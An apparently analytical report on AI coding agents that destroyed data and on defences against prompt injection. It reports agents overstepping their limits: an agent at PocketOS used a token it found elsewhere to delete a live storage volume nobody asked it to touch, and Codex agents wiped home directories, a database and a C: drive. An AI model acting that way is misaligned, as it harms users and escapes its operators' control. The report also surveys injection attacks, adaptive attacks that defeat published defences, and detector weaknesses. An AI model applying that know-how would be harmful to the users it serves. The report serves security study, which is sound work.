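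The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. To get access, it searched for an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

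When Crane wrote his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and he had spent the day helping its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

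Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared together. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps backups elsewhere in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The data was later recovered, which supports his claim that it survived, but PocketOS could not use it for at least 30 hours.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, though he concedes that Railway's design did not make the choice obvious and led users towards a token with too much access. Both may be partly right. Apart from a scheme for third-party apps, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes only limit which projects can be reached. He does not mention one that could change domains but not delete a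 database, which is what Crane needed.

The agent's "confession", which has attracted the most attention, is weak evidence about the cause. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. A model writes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question that already implies fault, so it may not reflect what led to the action. One of the rules the agent quoted covered destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so the deletion arguably broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording.

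Secondary reports have introduced errors. OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a "30-hour outage". In Crane's account, the 30 hours were his wait for an answer about recovery, and his customers were already working again from the old backup. The summary also reports significant data loss, which was true when Crane wrote his account but not after Railway recovered the database.

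### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. In the system card, OpenAI warned that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, sometimes by deleting important data, and advised users to supervise Sol on long coding tasks. Reports of deleted data began on 10 July.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* summarises the first well-known case. On 10 July, the technology investor Matt Shumer was using Codex for a cleanup task in Ultra, a mode that gives the agent a high degree of autonomy. The main agent had started a subagent to review its work, and the subagent made an error with the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, where a Mac keeps the user's personal files. The subagent then began deleting the whole directory, and had deleted most of the files before Shumer stopped it. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production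 Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Shumer acknowledged giving Codex full access to the computer.

Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked Sol for seed data, made-up records for testing a program on his own machine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the users table and any tables linked to it. The project's settings listed the live database's address as that of the test database, so the cleanup erased real records. A person running the same tests could have made the same mistake, but Lemos had asked only for data, and the agent did not check which database the address pointed to before emptying the tables.

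Ticong describes a third case, in which the agent passed a wrong file path to a subagent. The developer, Kudish, recovered the data from backups. The database entries on Shumer and Lemos do not mention any recovery.

Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, responded on 16 July in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. He said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. The deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. The model would try to point the home-directory setting at a temporary folder, then make "an honest mistake" and delete the real home directory.

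Sottiaux also said in the statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, that Codex should not behave this way even with full access. He promised extra safeguards and a detailed post-mortem, and said such deletions happened "extremely rarely". Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported on 20 August that OpenAI had patched the fault.

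Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's loss well, but not Lemos's. In Lemos's case, the agent emptied a database because of a wrong address in the project's settings, so fixing the home-directory error would not have helped him. The explanation also leaves open how much responsibility lies with users who turned the protections off. OpenAI had offered full access, and had reported in its own card for Sol that the model tended to overstep.

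Replays might have missed both losses. In the home-directory error, the model's reasoning would presumably have described a harmless plan to remove a temporary folder, so a monitor that relied on that reasoning could have let the deletion through. To catch the loss in Lemos's case, the simulator would have had to recognise that the test address led to a live database.

### Deletions on Windows

A user of the Codex app for Windows reported another large deletion on 12 August 2026. Over about seven minutes, a command that should have affected only a project folder deleted files from the root of the C: drive, the folder that holds installed programs, and other directories. Windows still started, but many of its functions and applications no longer worked. TRIM was enabled on the drive, which makes recovery less likely because it lets a solid-state drive clear the space that deleted files occupied.

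In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project directory. The student says Codex instead began deleting the whole C: drive. The student noticed only when error messages appeared about files Codex lacked permission to delete, and by then had lost about 700 GB. The student had to repair the operating system and planned to try recovery software. The student's account is the only evidence for this case, but the case closely resembles an earlier one.

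The student said the model was "GPT Codex 5.4", which is older than Sol, so deletions on this scale are not unique to GPT-5.6. Both Windows deletions went well beyond the home directory, so they may have a different cause from the one Sottiaux described. As with the virtual machines, the student had approved a deletion, but the agent deleted the wrong things.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

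The rate at which agents destroy data is the number of destructive actions divided by the number of tasks in which they could have occurred. Public reports give neither number. Suppose the "handful" of reports OpenAI investigated was five. The rate would be one in 2,000 if users had run 10,000 tasks with full access, but one in two million if they had run ten million. Without the total number of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether "extremely rarely" is a fair description.

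The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of losses. Someone who restores a folder from a backup may never mention the loss. A widely seen post, such as Shumer's with 4.5 million views, can also prompt other users to report their own losses. A cluster of reports in the week after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model is more destructive than the last. In Sol's case, the replays and OpenAI's monitoring are better evidence because both include a comparison with GPT-5.5.

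Collections of incidents have the same problem, along with problems in how they count. The AI Incident Database lists the losses of Shumer and Lemos as separate incidents but cites the same four press reports for both, so a count of reports would include each article twice. The database also groups some similar cases as "variants" of one incident, so its total depends partly on what its editors consider new.

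Cyera has counted 188 cases, but it sells data security products and so has an interest in counting broadly. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions is much narrower, covering only the company's own models in its own evaluations and internal use. Anthropic has a reason to play down the harm, but it can search its own records, including for actions that nobody outside noticed. The two totals would not be comparable even if both were complete. A collection from many products and companies cannot include all the work that went normally, whereas a developer with such records could also count the tasks that ended without trouble and calculate how often these actions occur in its own use.

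## Training models to resist injections, and detectors that screen content

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, and they can also run a separate program, called a detector, that checks the content an agent reads for injections. Most commercial agents use both. These defenses work only against injection, so they would not have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database, which had a different cause.

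### Adversarial training

The simplest training uses a fixed collection of known injections. Such collections are small, so a model can learn their particular patterns and remain vulnerable to others. Adversarial training replaces the collection with an attacker that keeps producing new injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built such an attacker. A round of training goes roughly as follows.

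1. The training software picks an ordinary agent task, such as answering a question from a mailbox, and a place where an outsider could plausibly have put text. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
2. The attacker, itself a language model, writes an injection, tries it on the agent, sees what the agent does and revises it. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any injection that changes something a real attacker could not reach.
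4. The software inserts the injection, and the agent continues with the task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the agent does what the injection asked. The agent earns a reward if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates both models.

If the agent earned rewards only for ignoring the injection, it could learn to abandon any task that looked suspicious. As the agent improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments, an attacker that faced only one agent tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many models at once. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

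OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red out of its products. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web pages.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that its attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public injection contest, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of that lead comes from practising on the target, since GPT-5.5 also did much better when it could practise. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got an expensive item repriced at $0.50 and another customer's order cancelled.

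It is less clear how well the training protects GPT-5.6 against attacks it was not trained on. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. The lower scores are partly due to the choice of strong attacks, but every attack in these tests came from GPT-Red, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

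GPT-5.6 resisted every attack written by people in the contest's 2025 dataset, but those in Gray Swan's newer collection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI reports covers only direct injections by GPT-Red, not injections in web pages or mail.

GPT-Red's training also has gaps. It included fewer attacks that use images or take several turns, and each attack could change only one tool result or a limited set of files. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

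### StruQ and SecAlign

Earlier methods tried to teach models a clearer boundary between instructions and data. With *StruQ* (2024), the application puts the user's prompt and the outside data in separate parts of the input, marked with reserved tokens. A filter strips those tokens from the outside data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains the training, which mixes ordinary examples with examples whose data contains an instruction that the correct answer ignores. Known hand-written attacks succeeded against StruQ close to 0% of the time.

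SecAlign instead trains models on preferences. For each input with an injection, the training data pairs an answer to the user with an answer to the injection, and the model learns to favour the answer to the user. Meta SecAlign, the version used in most later tests, applies this to Meta's open Llama models.

Meta SecAlign's developers reported that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 2% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used attacks that adapted to the defence and succeeded 96% of the time. They also defeated StruQ in every case they tried. *SecOPD* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a single benchmark. Against Meta SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 94.0%, close to the 97.9% it achieved with no defence.

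A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), reports much better results for Meta SecAlign, but its attacks were probably much weaker than those Nasr and colleagues used. Even with no defence, its six adaptive attacks succeeded on average only about 32% of the time on one small model and about 14% on another. With Meta SecAlign, those rates fell to 12.5% and 5.0%.

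Unfamiliar material also weakens the protection. *LocalAlign* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign on questions about research papers. Simple attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time, and adaptive versions succeeded 56.0% of the time.

The timing of an injection also affects how well training protects against it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) compares injections that take effect at once with injections that stay dormant until a later message from the user. Meta SecAlign reduced the success of immediate injections from 18.7% to zero, but 11.8% of the delayed ones still worked. By the time the delayed injections took effect, the instruction was part of the conversation history and the newest message was a harmless one from the user. Training a model to distrust a tool result when it arrives may not prevent the model from acting on it later.

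Even the results for fixed attacks depend on the set-up. SecAlign's own test software gives an attack success rate of 0.5% on InjecAgent. *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that this software adds a reminder of the user's task and counts malformed outputs as failed attacks. For a model with no defence, the reminder reduced the success rate of basic injections from 46% to 10%, so SecAlign may be only partly responsible for the low rate.

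### What a detector does

A detector screens what goes into the agent's model and leaves the model itself unchanged. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one for browsing agents. Its authors include staff of Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and so has a commercial interest in the result.

The developer first marks every tool that could return untrusted content, such as those that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events or uploaded files. Whenever the agent calls one of these tools, the detector checks the raw result rather than another model's summary, because an injection may have influenced the summary or been left out of it. The check runs while the agent's model plans its next step, which hides most of the delay.

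If the detector finds an injection, the software replaces the tool result with a notice that it has blocked the content. Without the notice, the agent might assume that the tool had failed and try again. The notice leaves out the injection's wording, because the agent could follow it while trying to explain it to the user. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model.

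Other products respond differently. Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content, including images and deceptive buttons, and a hit changes how Claude behaves.

### False alarms and misses

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pages it flags, and its miss rate is the share of injections it lets through. Most detectors give each page a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a page counts as malicious. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

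When injections are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag mostly harmless pages. Suppose agents read a million pages, 100 of which contain an injection, and a detector catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pages. It would flag 90 pages that contain injections and about 10,000 that don't.

| Pages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with an injection | 90 | 10 |
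| 999,900 harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,089 alarms, and only 90 of them, less than 1%, are real. The example assumes that injections are more common than Khodayari and colleagues found, which was about 8 pages per million. At the rate they found, about seven alarms in 10,000 would be real.

False alarms interrupt a user's work. If a task involves 50 harmless pages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Users who see many false alarms may start to ignore them or turn the detector off.

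BrowseSafe's detector is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long page, because it splits the page into chunks and blocks the whole page if it flags any chunk. If each of 20 chunks has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly blocking the page is about 2%. Splitting can also cause the detector to miss an injection spread over several chunks, because each chunk may look harmless on its own.

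### BrowseSafe

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from 14,719 artificial web pages. They took text from real websites, removed personal details and put the text into realistic page layouts. They then gave every page harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, and had language models write injections for about half of the pages. Some injections were in hidden parts of the page, and others were in visible text rewritten to fit the page's subject.

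Zhang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on three-quarters of the pages and tested it on the rest. The detector missed about 16% of the injections. They say they set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, but their published results imply a rate nearer 2%. Of the pages the detector flagged, 97.8% contained an injection, but that figure depends on half the test pages being attacks. If only one page in 10,000 contained an injection, as in the example above, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

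The detector did better than the general-purpose models of the time, which missed about 13% to 23% of injections and mostly raised more false alarms. It also took less than a second, compared with 23 to 36 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta's PromptGuard-2, a much smaller detector, missed nearly 80% of the injections.

Zhang and colleagues found that the BrowseSafe detector handled new websites better than new attacks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching injections and avoiding false alarms. F1 was 0.905 on the ordinary split and 0.935 when the test websites were kept out of training, but it fell to 0.863 for types of attack not in the training data and to 0.788 for injections in unfamiliar places on the page.

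Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors and models and found that detection varied with an attack's language and wording. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of injections caught and the share of harmless pages passed. It was lowest for attacks that use languages other than English (76.0%) and highest for attempts to extract the system prompt (85.0%). It was also higher for blunt commands (84.9%) than for instructions in professional language (77.1%). The email in Anthropic's mailbox test, which referred to "mailbox hygiene", was closer to the professional kind.

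### BrowseSafe++

Artificial injections may differ from the ones agents encounter in use. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another project involving Perplexity staff, therefore started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Removing duplicates left about 1.09 million candidates. Three language models each voted twice on every candidate, and 58,036 pages got at least four of the six votes.

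These pages are better evidence of exposure than the web crawls, because an agent in real use had opened them. They do not show how often the agent obeyed the injections. Chen and colleagues do not say how many pages the agent read in total, so the rate of exposure is unknown. Some of the injections may also have been tests by researchers or curious users.

The collection also shows the base-rate problem in practice. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, including duplicates. Even if it had flagged every confirmed injection, only about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged would have been real attacks by the voting standard.

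Chen and colleagues kept each injection unchanged and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. They paired every page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection, so that a detector could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks. The benchmark has 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain injections from the deployed agent's pages and the rest come from BrowseSafe. Each page is available as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot and Markdown, which is text with simple formatting marks.

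They trained two small detectors on the pairs, one for text and one for screenshots, and called both BrowseSafe-Guard. The table compares the detectors with two recent general-purpose models that received only written instructions. The miss rates are calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Form of the page | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 1.4% | 2% |
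| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 7.4% | 6% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 5.8% | 8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 6.1% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 14.3% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 15.1% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 13.8% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 4.0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Markdown | 3.8% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Accessibility tree | 4.8% | 23% |

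Astra caught nearly all the injections but flagged about one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 raised fewer false alarms and missed a fifth or more of the injections. BrowseSafe-Guard avoided much of this trade-off, but unlike the general-purpose models, it had been trained on pages produced by the same process as the test pages. False alarms may be rarer on ordinary websites than in this test, because the test's harmless pages are copies of pages that had been targeted with an injection.

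BrowseSafe-Guard was much more accurate with HTML than with the other forms, although Chen and colleagues checked that the injection appeared in all of them. The form also affected which attacks detectors caught. Detection of explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions fell by only 4 percentage points in Markdown, compared with 14 to 16 points for some subtler types. Checking several forms can therefore help. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single form and 87.7% when an attack counted as caught if it was flagged in any of the three text forms. That rule would also include the false alarms from all three.

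Chen and colleagues cover 12 kinds of website and dozens of languages, but they don't report accuracy separately for each kind or language. In about a quarter of pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. About 89% of the injected pages contain English injections, so the overall scores are weak evidence of accuracy on attacks in other languages.

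A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models tasks to carry out on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked only to classify the page. Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and Astra did so on 1.6%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, since the agents had instructions not to pause for confirmation and partial compliance counted as following. But they suggest that a separate check helps even when the agent's own model is good at spotting attacks.

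### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues make the broadest case against published defences. They tested 12, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, so some of the criticism comes from inside companies that build agents.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
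|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |
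| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences.

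This is strong evidence that a defence can be insecure even when fixed attacks rarely succeed against it. It is weaker evidence about how often attacks would succeed in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, and their attacks on detectors could see each detector's confidence score. They tested whether an attacker could defeat each defence, not what resources the attacker would need. They also tested each defence separately and on models that are now old. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

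Developers reply that they now train models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find weaknesses so that they can be patched before criminals exploit them. Nasr and colleagues partly support this approach. Citing earlier work on image recognition, they argue that adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if the attacks improve during training, and then only against attacks similar to those used in training.

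More recent results fit that view. In *SecPO* (2026), adversarial training of an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the average success rate of three adaptive attacks to 9.2%, compared with 92.6% for Meta SecAlign. GPT-5.6 is a much larger model, and its results against GPT-Red also fit that view. However, a stronger attacker can undo much of the gain, as when Gray Swan's newest version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5 in coding.

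Developers also argue that combining several layers of defence makes attackers work harder. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding BrowseSafe-Guard to an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and could revise the injection after each failure.

| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
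| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, which helps if most attackers copy text they have found elsewhere. Against an attacker who keeps revising the injection, it less than doubled the number of attempts needed. An automated attacker could easily make the seven extra attempts, unless the extra failures led someone to notice and block it. The detector also stopped the agent from completing almost 7% of ordinary tasks, which would affect users whether or not anyone attacked them.

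## Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Training and detectors make injections fail more often, but a persistent attacker can still get some through. Other defences use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can do after an injection succeeds. These restrictions hold however the attacker words the injection, because the software that enforces them does not interpret the text. However, they also restrict the agent's legitimate work.

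### CaMeL on one task

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which extends Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two language models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, where someone else may have planted an instruction. CaMeL handles the task roughly as follows.

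1. The planner, a language model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It opens the notes and stores their text in a variable that the planner never sees.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
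4. The interpreter labels every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The address inherits its label from the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies it. A policy for sending mail might require a recipient the user already trusts.

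If the planted instruction is to delete the user's files, it fails because the program has no step that deletes files and nothing in the notes can add one. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only the actions in a plan made from trusted information.

An attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run exactly as written and send the document to the attacker. Willison acknowledges that his original two-model design had this flaw. CaMeL's labels are meant to correct it by showing that the address came from an untrusted source.

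However, Bob's real address comes from the same notes and has the same label, so the policy has to rely on other evidence, such as the user's address book, or the user has to approve the message. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is worried by the prospect of users having to think about such policies.

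CaMeL can also leave a task half finished, because it checks each call only when the program reaches it and may deny one partway through. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks some rules against the whole program before anything runs. For example, it can reject a program that would disconnect a company computer without an approval step.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59. The SecureClaw developers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to their set-up, which may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks.

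In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of the fixed plan from that of the policies. They ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policy checks off and on. The table counts only the attack runs that finished.

| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
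| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call. Turning on the policies stopped the last few attacks but nearly halved the share of tasks completed, though the size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results may understate how much the policies help against someone who deliberately tampers with addresses and amounts.

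Two of the five successful attacks occurred on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a fixed program, but that program could call whichever tool the file named, which gave the file's author control of the agent.

Planning in advance reduces task completion less for more recent models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others, with CaMeL's policies turned off. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

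In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating that zero as evidence of general resistance. Against the attacks tested, a user of a recent model would therefore give up a lot of usefulness for very little security. CaMeL's benefit could be larger against stronger attacks, which could succeed more often against an unprotected model but would still be unable to add a step to a fixed plan.

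### Attacks outside the guarantee

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, three agents were each running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the material summarised and put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as the user's words and added an email to an outsider.

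Every attack that still succeeded in their benchmark passed from one agent to another in this way. Their remedy makes agents send instructions and data separately, so the receiving planner never sees the data. This stopped all the attacks but lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the program skips a change because a bank balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance but keeps its public label. An attacker could exploit this only if the planner happened to write a program with this structure. Garby and colleagues' own agent runs on an interpreter whose label tracking they proved sound with a proof checker.

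That agent completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its checks on, twice CaMeL's rate. It does this partly by letting the planner declare in advance that certain untrusted data is acceptable for a certain purpose. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can show that the payment details came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to take them from there. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers met the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

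### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data. Its agent chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does, rather than needing a complete plan at the start. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted, so the model can still take consequential actions.

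Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The agent has to know whether the emails contain a request before it can decide what to do next. FIDES sends them to an isolated model that can answer only yes or no, and shows the answer to the main model. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't use it to pass a new instruction to the main model.

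FIDES enforces two basic policies. A consequential action can go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context, and data can go only to people its label allows to read it. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without the restricted yes-or-no answers. The completion rates below are simple averages over the four areas of work.

| Agent | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful injections |
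|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Off | 84% | 152 |
| Basic agent | On | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both enforce the policies. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables better, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with policies grew to 16 points. All these models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

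FIDES's confidentiality guarantee also has a gap, which its designers deliberately accepted. It covers data that the agent sends, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. Preventing this would mean blocking many tool calls as soon as the agent had read anything confidential.

### Simpler limits on access

A developer can restrict an agent without labelling every value by limiting its capabilities. Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context window or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

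For example, a research assistant can browse the open web and fill in forms if its browser holds none of the user's logins. A coding agent can change a company's live systems if it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also change configuration partway through, for instance by starting on the open web and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

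Meta supports the rule with a design argument but gives no measured result. The argument is sound for data theft, which needs all three capabilities. For other harm, whether it holds depends largely on what the developer counts as sensitive. Meta also says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The coding agent in Meta's example satisfies the rule but could still delete a live database, as the agent at PocketOS did.

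Chrome limits which websites its agent can reach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which sites are relevant to each task. The agent may only read some of these sites, while on others it may also click and type. For example, an agent collecting ingredients from a recipe site and ordering them from a grocer might be able to read both sites but act only on the grocer's. If an advertisement contained an instruction to open the user's webmail, the gating function should block the attempt. The function does not see page content, so instructions on a page cannot make it add a site.

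The browser enforces some of these limits directly. It is supposed to withhold frames from unrelated sites, including most advertisements, before the page reaches the model. It also limits model-written web addresses to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data to an attacker's server. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but no raw page content, and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal.

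Google Cloud promises that the critic will veto a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but gives no success rate. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to test each engineering change, but doesn't publish the results either. The case for Chrome's limits therefore also rests on their design. The initial version implemented only part of that design, tracking only the sites where the agent could both read and act. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could still read a frame from another site.

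By default, OpenAI's Codex runs with no network access and in a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that usually confines its edits to the current workspace, the folder the user is working in. If the model generates a command to delete something elsewhere, the operating system blocks it, whether the command came from an injection or a mistake. Few other defences work against both. With the network off, the command also cannot send files to an attacker or a deletion request to a cloud service.

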